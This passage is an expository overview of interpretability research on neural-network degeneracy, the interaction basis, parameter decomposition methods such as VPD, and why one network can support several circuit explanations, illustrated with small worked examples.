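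Real networks are rarely exactly degenerate, so Bushnaq and colleagues measure volume at a chosen tolerance ε. They replace the training loss with the mean squared difference from the network's own outputs, and define the effective parameter count as twice the learning coefficient at that tolerance. For the one-weight loss 0.01w² + w⁴, this count is 0.52 at ε = 0.01, where the w⁴ term dominates, and 0.99 at ε = 0.000001, where the w² term dominates. They leave the choice of tolerance open but suggest using the variation between training runs as a guide.

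To remove the first two kinds of degeneracy, they propose describing each layer in new coordinates, the interaction basis:

1. Rotate the activations to their principal directions, drop any direction with no variance and rescale the others to equal variance.
2. Rotate again, to the principal directions of the output's gradients with respect to these new coordinates.
3. Drop the directions that do not affect the output, and rescale the rest according to their effect.

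In the two-weight model with first-layer weight a, the hidden activation is ax, which is x at (1, 1) and 10x at (10, 0.1). Step 1 divides this activation by |a|, giving x in both cases. In general, applying any invertible linear map to a layer's activations leaves the interaction basis the same up to reflections, unless two directions affect the output equally.

A follow-up study found that a variant of this basis gave sparse, interpretable descriptions of toy models but was "much less useful when applied to LLMs". Invariance alone therefore did not make the coordinates meaningful. The basis may fall short because a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, while the basis has at most one direction per dimension.

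The same paper argues that degeneracy may favour modular networks. If two parts of a network do not interact, moving along a free direction in one leaves the free directions in the other available, so their degeneracies add up. The argument assumes that the connections between the parts stay fixed, and real tasks may have few modular solutions. It therefore gives a reason to look for modules but does not prove that training produces them.

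### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition searches for directions that are degenerate only on some inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that writes a network's weights as a sum of components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. Removing the others changes the weights but not the output on that input. The learning coefficient, by contrast, measures degeneracy over all the data.

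*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a complete language model with 67 million weights. Its method, VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces UVᵀ plus a small remainder. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies every piece by a number between its importance and 1, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. Some of these multipliers are random, and an adversary chooses others to do as much damage as possible. Further penalties keep the number of important pieces small.

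The requirement to tolerate any combination of removals rules out a trivial solution in which each training example has its own component that reproduces the right output when all the others are off. Such a lookup table would not explain how the network works, and it would usually fail when other components were partly on.

VPD found about 10,000 active pieces in 24 matrices. On average, 205 of them were important for any one token. Many had a recognisable role, and those in attention layers typically spanned several heads. The researchers edited one piece by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

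However, the account is incomplete. The original model had a loss of 2.71. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Stronger adversaries also found damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces. Predictions diverged from the original model's by 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and by 40.2 after 320.

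The criteria behind VPD are mostly invariant. If one matrix grows by a factor c and its partner shrinks by the same factor, the pieces of each matrix can be rescaled to match, and removing them has the same effect on the output as before. This also works for the invertible matrices inside attention heads, because they turn rank-one pieces into rank-one pieces. Every good decomposition therefore has a counterpart at each equivalent setting of the weights. But the penalty on the remainder depends on the scale of the weights, and the optimiser's path can too, so separate runs of the method may not find matching decompositions.

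Each piece UVᵀ has the same scaling symmetry as the two-weight model, since multiplying U by c and dividing V by c leaves the product unchanged. To compare how strongly pieces respond to an activation vector φ, Bushnaq and colleagues use ‖U‖(V·φ). Rescaling by a positive c doesn't change this measure, but a negative c flips its sign, so the sign is arbitrary. The measure also changes with the choice of coordinates inside an attention head, even when the piece's importance does not.

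In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) describe parameter decompositions as non-unique without an added constraint. Their method decomposes weights and activations together and requires each weight component to read or write features found in the activations. They applied it to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times the size of the one VPD decomposed, and recovered mechanisms behind a well-known circuit that identifies which person a sentence refers to.

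### Several explanations for one network

A network can have more than one explanation even when both its function and its weights are fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this in networks that computed logical functions of a few inputs and were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different subsets of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single subset could have several valid interpretations. When they started from proposed algorithms and looked for matches in the network, they found that several algorithms matched the same network and that one algorithm could match different parts of it.

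Redundancy is one reason a network can have more than one sufficient circuit for the same behavior. Suppose two hidden neurons both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network answers yes if their sum exceeds ½. Removing either neuron leaves every answer unchanged, so each is a sufficient circuit without the other. A parameter decomposition could avoid choosing between them, because the weights into the two neurons form a rank-one matrix and can count as one piece.

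Interpretation adds another kind of freedom. For inputs x and y that are each 0 or 1, consider

h₁ = ReLU(x + y), h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂.

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A logical explanation is that h₁ detects "x or y", h₂ detects "x and y", and the output is true when the first holds and the second doesn't. An arithmetical explanation is that h₁ is the sum of the inputs, h₂ is the digit to carry in binary addition, and the output is the digit that remains. Both explanations give the right answer for all four input pairs.

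An intervention can distinguish the arithmetic account from the logical one. Setting h₁ to 2 while holding h₂ at 0 produces an output of 2, as the arithmetic predicts. Under the logical account, 1 and 2 are the same signal, so the output should be 1. But no input puts the network in that state, so whether the result counts against the logical account depends on whether the explanation is meant to cover only the network's normal operation or also what happens when someone edits it.
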